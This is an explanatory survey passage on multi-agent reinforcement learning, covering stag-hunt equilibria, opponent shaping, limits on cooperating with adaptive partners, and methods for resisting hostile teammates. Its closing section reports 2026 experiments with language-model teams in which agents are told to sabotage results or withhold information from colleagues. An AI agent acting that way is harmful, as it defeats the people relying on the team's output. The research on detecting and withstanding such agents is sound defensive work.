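*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) studies which equilibrium policy gradient learners reach in a stag hunt. Two stag hunters earn 4 each and two hare hunters earn 1 each. If only one hunts the stag, the hare hunter earns 3 and the stag hunter earns c, which can be a large loss. The minmax value is 1, since a hare hunter never earns less, and both players earn exactly 1 if they settle on hares.

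Hunting the stag pays only if the other player is likely enough to do the same. If both players start below that threshold, the gradient pushes both towards hares. When the starting probabilities are uniformly random, the chance that both are below it is the square of the threshold, so the chance of reaching the stag equilibrium is at most 1 minus that square. For the values of c that Tang and colleagues tested, their theorem gives these limits:

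| Lone stag hunter's payoff, c | Required probability that the other hunts the stag | Highest possible chance of reaching the stag equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 86% | 27% |
| −20 | 95% | 9% |
| −50 | 98% | 4% |
| −100 | 99% | 2% |

In ten runs for each value of c, a standard policy gradient method rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and less often as c fell. Giving each player the sum of both rewards makes cooperation easier to reach, lowering the threshold from 99 to 49 per cent at c = −100. But Tang and colleagues found that sharing rewards was not enough in more complex games.

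Their remedy, reward randomisation, draws random payoffs for the game, trains a pair of agents on each version, and tests every pair in the original game. They call the algorithm RPG, but it is unrelated to rational policy gradient. They prove that if payoffs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance that at least one of N pairs finds the stag equilibrium is at least 1 − 0.6^N.

A direct count gives a slightly lower figure of 3/8 per draw, or 1 − 0.625^N for at least one success in N draws. In a quarter of the random games, hunting the stag is better whatever the other player does, so training always reaches it. In another quarter, each player does best by matching the other, and by symmetry training reaches the stag half the time. The difference between the formulas hardly matters, since under either one, ten draws give about a 99 per cent chance of at least one success, however large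 the loss in the original game.

For larger games, Tang and colleagues train pairs of agents with random weights on the events that earn rewards, then continue training the best pair with the original rewards. They report that this method found cooperative strategies in two grid worlds and the online game Agar.io, where policy gradient with advanced exploration methods had failed.

The trainer controls both players during this search, but in deployment the ego agent may meet a hare hunter and lose heavily. Tang and colleagues therefore also train an agent with opponents drawn from the discovered strategies, so that it learns to recognise and adapt to each one, which cannot work in a one-round game.

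### Influencing how a partner learns

Ordinary policy gradient treats the partner's policy as fixed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if the partner does not yet respond to the ego agent's moves, defecting earns 1 to 2 points more per round than cooperating, so two ordinary learners tend to end up defecting.

An ego agent can change this by making cooperation more rewarding for its partner than defection. Suppose it always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability b after its partner defects. If the partner defects once, it gains 2 points in that round and loses an average of 3(1 − b) in the next. Steady cooperation is therefore a patient partner's best response if b is at most 1/3. The ego agent benefits from a low b only after its partner has learned to cooperate, so an ordinary gradient leaves out most of the benefit.

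LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a method Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, includes the partner's next learning step in the ego agent's gradient, as RPG's manipulators later did. Unlike ordinary learners, pairs of LOLA learners came to cooperate through tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last move.

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher et al., 2018) later showed that LOLA learners can fail to converge, and proposed a more stable variant. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu et al., 2022) avoided the higher-order gradients by learning over the course of the partner's training. Its agents cooperated with each other but learned one of Press and Dyson's extortion strategies against ordinary learners. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that shaping without higher-order gradients might reduce the computation RPG needs, though they did not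 test this.

### Why no learner can cooperate with every adaptive partner

LOLA assumes a particular kind of learning partner. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, asked whether an agent could do without such assumptions, and proved that it could not. Their proof has these premises:

- The players repeat a matrix game for ever. The ego agent knows its payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, but not its partner's strategy.
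- The partner can follow any rule based on the history of play, and its own payoffs do not matter.
- The partner is open-ended. If the ego agent commits to one action, its long-run average payoff approaches a value that depends on the action but not on anything that happened earlier.
- The ego agent succeeds if its long-run average is at least as high as the best fixed action would have earned from the start, allowing for how the partner would have responded. Any shortfall is its adaptive regret.

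Open-ended partners always forgive earlier mistakes, which rules out grim triggers. If grim triggers were allowed, the result would be easy to prove, because the ego agent would have to guess which kind of partner it had, as with the two trigger partners in the five-round game. A wrong guess would permanently lower its return.

Even with this forgiveness, every learning algorithm has a partner that defeats it. The proof uses a game with N actions in which matching pays 1 and anything else pays 0. Some open-ended partner leaves the algorithm with an adaptive regret of at least

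½ × ((N − 2)/N − d)²,

where d can be as small as one likes. The bound is close to 0.32 for ten actions and approaches 1/2 as N grows, but is uninformative for two actions.

The proof uses a different partner depending on whether the algorithm ever stops exploring. If the algorithm eventually commits to one action, the partner plays at random until the algorithm has almost certainly settled. From then on, whenever the ego agent's previous action was the one the algorithm was least likely to settle on, the partner plays that action too. Otherwise it continues at random. The ego agent therefore usually averages 1/N and never discovers that another action would earn 1.

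If the algorithm never stops exploring, the partner predicts how long the ego agent will keep its current action. The partner plays at random for that long, and starts matching only if the ego agent still hasn't switched. The ego agent would eventually earn 1 in every round if it stuck with any action, but it almost always switches too early. Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two constructions to cover algorithms that may or may not stop exploring.

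In both cases, the ego agent mostly sees a partner that plays at random, so every action earns 1/N and nothing it observes favours one over another. Requiring partners to be rational and competent does not exclude these partners. After any history, each one still averages 1, the highest possible payoff, with an ego agent that commits to the right action, because a finite delay does not change a long-run average. If the reward is shared, each is therefore a best response to some ego policy and is competent throughout the game.

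The partner in the proof knows the ego agent's algorithm and exploits it, so the result does not show that learners fail with the partners they are likely to meet. For algorithms that may or may not settle, this partner may also need a strategy that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

Assuming that partners adapt quickly would exclude some reasonable ones. Earlier guarantees required that the ego agent could judge an action within a bounded, or slowly growing, number of rounds. Fictitious play, a classic learning rule that responds to the other player's average past behaviour, violates this requirement. After a thousand rounds of one action, a partner using fictitious play may need more than a thousand rounds of another before it changes its response.

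Loftin and Oliehoek suggest restricting why a partner adapts instead of how fast. One proposal requires the partner's strategy to be the simplest best response to its beliefs about the ego agent. A partner that is certain the ego agent will always play one action would then play the matching action, with no trigger or waiting period. The other limits how many levels of reasoning about each other's reasoning the partner's strategy can depend on. They did not develop a learning algorithm with guarantees under either assumption.

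## Partners that are hostile after training

The training methods described so far try to keep saboteurs out of the ego agent's practice. After deployment, a partner may still try to make the task fail, because someone has tampered with the partner or because it has other goals. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) points out that most research on ad hoc teamwork gives all players the same reward, although an agent should not assume that everyone it meets is a potential collaborator. An agent that has never practised with a saboteur may be unprepared for one, but this matters only if practice could have improved its result.

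### How likely a saboteur has to be

Suppose the partner is hostile with probability q and otherwise follows a cooperative policy σ. When a hostile partner can hold the payoff at its minimum m, an ego agent with policy π expects

(1 − q) × U(π, σ) + q × m.

The second term is the same for every policy, so the best policy with willing partners is also the best overall. Leaving such saboteurs out of training therefore does not make the agent perform worse.

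Practice with hostile partners can help when the ego agent can protect itself. Suppose it can earn 60 by working alone, whatever its partner does, or 100 by relying on a partner that leaves it with 0 with probability q. Relying on the partner earns 100(1 − q) on average, so working alone is better once q exceeds 0.4. Working alone is realistic in some tasks. Wang and colleagues note that two agents acting independently may already earn high returns, although coordination earns more.

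An agent trained only with willing partners learns to rely on them. If half its partners turn out to be hostile, it averages 50 points, less than the 60 it could have earned alone. In plain adversarial training, the partner is always hostile, so the ego agent learns to work alone. It then earns 40 points less with each willing partner than it could by cooperating.

An agent that can switch strategies during the task does better than either fixed strategy. The same task could be split into ten equal rounds, each worth 10 with a willing partner, 6 alone and 0 if the partner betrays the agent. An agent that relies on its partner until the first betrayal, and then works alone, earns 100 with a willing partner and at least 54 with a hostile one. On average, this beats always working alone as long as q is below about 0.87. A saboteur gains nothing by cooperating at first, because each cooperative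 round gives the ego agent 4 points more than working alone. The calculation would change if one betrayal could ruin earlier work. The agent also has to learn to switch, and training gives it no incentive to do so if no partner ever betrays it.

### Limiting the harm a partner can do in one step

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to avoid situations in which a partner could hurt them badly. They define a partner's power over the ego agent as the return the ego agent would lose if the partner made the most harmful move available now and then went back to its usual policy. The ego agent maximises

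return − λ × total power,

where the total adds up the partner's power at every step of the game.

In one of their matrix games, action X earns 3 unless the other player attacks, in which case it earns 0, while action Y always earns 2. The other player's power is 3 under X and 0 under Y. The ego agent compares 3 − 3λ with 2 and prefers Y once λ exceeds 1/3. In a one-step game like this, λ has the same effect as the probability q of a hostile partner. For the choice between 60 and 100, the objective gives a threshold of 0.4 for λ, the same as the threshold for q.

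For longer games, Li and Dennis relate the objective to a game in which, with probability λ, an adversary replaces the partner for one randomly chosen step. But summing power over 105 steps weights the danger 105 times as heavily as a single random replacement would, so the objective is closer to a game in which the adversary takes over at each step with probability λ.

Their first algorithm, Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR), creates training games of this second kind by replacing the partner's action with a harmful one at random steps. The second, Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM), calculates the partner's power at each step and subtracts it from the ego agent's reward. PRIM needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try the harmful move.

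Both apply the penalty throughout the game. If training penalised power only at the starting state, the ego agent would not expect a second attack, so it would be less careful with its partner after an attack than before one.

Li and Dennis tested both algorithms in a kitchen where one chef can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. Each soup needs three of the same ingredient, and nobody can take an ingredient out of a pot. The chefs share a nearby pot, and each also has a private pot further away. In 105 steps they can make nine soups if one of them uses the shared pot, or eight if both use their private pots. The ninth soup is risky because the other chef can spoil the shared pot with a wrong ingredient. With λ = 0.25, the results were:

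| Training | Return | Power over first chef | Power over second chef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |

PRIM cut the partner's power by about 60 per cent. With a willing partner, this lowered the return by about 10 per cent, roughly one soup in nine.

In a second version of the kitchen, mixing ingredients causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. Li and Dennis lowered λ to 0.0001, so SBPR inserted a harmful action only about once in 95 games. SBPR kept the full return of 105.0 but left power of 297,351 over one chef and 78,370 over the other. PRIM reduced both figures to below 140, with a return of 94.2. PRIM can account for rare disasters because it considers the harmful move at every step, not only when one occurs in training.

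Measuring a partner's power over a single step can miss sustained sabotage. In Cramped Room, blocking the plates for one step causes only a short delay, and the sum of many such delays may not reveal how dangerous a chef is if it blocks the plates all game. Li and Dennis leave multi-step deviations to future work.

### Training for a range of saboteurs

*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) studies teams in which an adversary may take control of one member after training. The other members don't know which member it controls or what its objective is. Each member has a type between 0 and 1, where a member of type 0 maximises the team's reward, a member of type 1 minimises it, and the values between represent other objectives.

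No trainer can practise against every type, so their method, BATPAL (Bayesian Type-Partitioned Adversarial Learning), groups adversaries by the damage they do to a reference team trained without any. Let Vmax be the reference team's normal return, Vmin the lowest return to which an adversary controlling the given member can reduce it, and V its return with a particular adversary. The severity of that adversary is

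(Vmax − V)/(Vmax − Vmin).

In the main experiments, Kazari and Dán divide this scale into four equal bands. Training then combines these parts:

1. For each band, an adversary learns to minimise the current team's return. A penalty keeps it in its band by pushing it back when its effect on the reference team becomes too large or too small.
2. A recurrent network estimates from the history of play whether an adversary is present, which member it controls and which band it belongs to.
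3. The team learns to maximise its reward, with these estimates as part of its input. It also plays some games without an adversary.

The bands indirectly require most of the adversaries to be competent. With an adversary in the mildest band, the reference team scores at least three quarters of the way from Vmin to Vmax, so at least one team policy does that well with it. Any blocker must be in the most severe band. The team can still learn from the other adversaries and from games without an adversary.

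Kazari and Dán prove that a team trained against band k of K has a regret of at most (k/K) × (Vmax − Vmin) against any adversary in that band. With four bands, the bound is a quarter of the range for the mildest band but the whole range for the most severe, where it is of little use. The bound assumes that the team sees the full state and has trained for that band alone, so it does not cover a single team that must guess the band.

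The tests of BATPAL covered foraging, a task where agents spread out to cover targets, and two battles from the video game StarCraft II. The attack in the table uses an adversary trained only to minimise the team's reward, after the team had finished learning. "Best rival" is the highest score among three other robust training methods, and the last column gives the score of a team that trained against this adversary and knew its type.

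| Task | Team size | BATPAL, no attack | Ordinary training, no attack | BATPAL, attacked | Ordinary training, attacked | Best rival, attacked | Known adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Spreading out | 3 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| StarCraft, smaller battle | 5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| StarCraft, larger battle | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

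The StarCraft scores are win rates. The other scores are rewards, rescaled so that the lowest in the comparison counts as 0. This makes the foraging result look worse than it is, because a score of 0.35 corresponds to about 70 per cent of the reward without an attack.

BATPAL showed no measurable loss in performance with cooperative teammates in these tasks, although training took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training. It depends heavily on its ability to adapt. In the smaller battle, removing the estimates of the adversary's type lowered the win rate under the same attack from 0.72 to 0.33. Replacing the estimates with the true type gave a similarly low win rate of 0.34 on this unfamiliar attack. Kazari and Dán suggest that this is because the type captures how severe an adversary is but not how it attacks.

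The cooperative teammates in these tests had all trained together, so the lack of a performance loss may not carry over to unfamiliar partners. The severity formula would rate a chef who walks anticlockwise in Coordination Ring as a severe adversary if the reference team could only walk clockwise. A team that treated this chef as an adversary might stop cooperating with a good partner.

The tests also favour the defenders, because the adversary usually controls only one member of a team of three to ten. In a two-player kitchen, it would control half the team. When Kazari and Dán let an adversary control several members in the larger battle, BATPAL's win rate under the same type of attack was 0.32 with two compromised members and zero with three, as it was for the two rival methods with three.

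### Risk aversion towards the partner

A risk-averse agent plans for a partner that does worse than expected. The work of Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, uses a solution concept called risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, which Mazumdar and colleagues introduced. If the partner takes action a with probability P(a), the ego agent values its policy π at

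−(1/τ) × log Σ P(a) e^(−τU(π, a)).

In this formula, τ sets the degree of risk aversion. When τ is close to zero, the value is close to the ordinary expected return. As τ grows, the worst outcome counts for more. The value is the same as if an adversary changed the partner's action probabilities to hurt the ego agent, but was penalized for moving them far from their original values. "Quantal response" means that players choose better actions more often but never choose any action with certainty.

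The choice between 60 and 100 shows the effect. With the payoffs rescaled to 0.6 and 1, the ego agent prefers to work alone once the probability of sabotage exceeds these thresholds:

| τ | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 4% |

A very cautious agent gives up expected return when the true probability of sabotage is below 40 per cent. The agent also needs some sign of danger in training, because an action with zero probability drops out of the formula. Quantal responses prevent this because their randomness gives every action, including sabotage, at least a small probability.

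Risk aversion does not help against a blocking action. In the three-column game, E adds the same amount to the sum for every ego policy, so it cannot change which policy is best, but it can make learning harder. If the partner plays E one time in ten and the ego agent mixes A and B equally, E receives 33 per cent of the weight in the learning signal at τ = 1 and 69 per cent at τ = 2.

Caution need not lower players' rewards, and can even raise them, when each player is penalised for its own effort. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two robots that push an object towards a target. Both are rewarded for getting it there, but each is penalised for the force it uses. In the ordinary equilibrium, each robot supplies a third of the required force, so the object stops short. Both would be better off if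 each supplied 40 per cent. A risk-averse robot pushes harder in case its partner pushes less, so moderate risk aversion brings the pair closer to 40 per cent. If the robots become more cautious still, the penalty for the extra effort outweighs the benefit.

Qu and colleagues also prove that, in two-player games with private costs, enough risk aversion removes equilibria in which one player leaves most of the effort to the other. A risk-averse player avoids contributing little because it would lose a lot if its partner stopped working. These results depend on the private costs, so they do not imply that agents can be cautious without lowering their return when the only payoff is a shared reward.

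Gonzales and colleagues tested their algorithm in a stag hunt on a 9 × 9 grid. When two agents meet, they earn 4 each if both carry a stag and 2 each if both carry a hare. If they carry different animals, the agent with the hare earns 2 and the other earns nothing. Agents with little risk aversion learned to hunt stags and earned a team return of about 60, while the most cautious settled on hares and earned about 20. Caution with a willing partner reduced the return by about two thirds. Switching from stags to hares only halves the reward for each successful meeting, so the cautious agents must also have had fewer of them.

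The researchers then made the partner unreliable by having it take a fixed action, such as moving in one direction, with probability δ at each step and otherwise follow its trained policy. As δ rose, the hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply. But the stag hunters started with a much higher return, and an agent that keeps a third of 60 does as well as one that keeps all of 20.

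The results in Cramped Room were more favourable. Gonzales and colleagues report that risk aversion barely affected returns with the agents' own partners. At δ = 0.3, moderately cautious agents kept 60 to 80 per cent of their return, while less cautious agents, risk-neutral agents and agents trained to play Nash equilibria kept under 40 per cent.

They also paired cautious agents with agents trained to play Nash equilibria, and report that the cautious agents earned up to three times as much reward as their partners. Both chefs receive the same reward for each soup, so the gap probably comes from the extra rewards for intermediate steps. It shows that the cautious agent did more of the work, but not that the pair delivered more soups.

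The experiments provide limited evidence about risk aversion because they all used a single random seed for training and because the meaning of τ is inconsistent. In the formulas, a larger τ makes agents more cautious, but the description of the experiments, which the account above follows, treats agents with a smaller τ as the cautious ones.

A partner that repeats a fixed action 30 per cent of the time is not a saboteur either, because it cooperates at most other steps and does not choose its mistakes to do harm. These tests show how well an agent copes with a faulty partner, but a deliberate attack could be much worse.

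### Language models with unreliable colleagues

Several experiments from 2026 measure how a group of language-model agents performs when some members do not cooperate. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) gave a main agent one, two or three unreliable colleagues and measured its accuracy on 1,000 tasks in each condition. With colleagues classed as misaligned, the results for three of the models were:

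| Main agent | One misaligned colleague | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.1% | 29.1% | 24.3% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 16.9% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.6% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

Other forms of unreliability did less damage. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 87.8 per cent with one "incomplete" colleague and 96.2 per cent with one "missed" colleague. Its average number of interaction rounds rose from 3.6 with one "missed" colleague to 5.1 with three. With misaligned colleagues, it used about three rounds however many there were. It may not have detected a problem that would have prompted it to repeat its requests or work around those colleagues.

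*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested sabotage in teams of language models that ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the Moon or at sea. One member of each team received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the result, but team performance barely fell, whatever the team's size. The paper suggests that discussion dilutes any opinion far from the group's.

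Differences in the hostile agent's power may explain why these results differ. In a group ranking, other members can outweigh a bad contribution, but an agent that needs a particular colleague's information may have no substitute for it. Tasks with a collective threshold can be just as fragile. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies a game in which players must together contribute enough to avoid the risk of a shared loss. One player that stops contributing in the final round can make the group fail, even when the others contribute their fair share.

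A group can also do badly without a designated saboteur. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents needed information that others could send without losing anything themselves, and all had instructions to maximise the group's success. Some models reached about 80 per cent of the best possible performance, while others stayed below 20 per cent, partly because agents withheld or delayed this information. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative.

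Diluting unusual opinions hurts a team when everyone is willing to help. The ranking teams also failed to make full use of members with expert knowledge, apparently because discussion pulled the experts' good rankings towards the average, just as it did the saboteur's bad ones.
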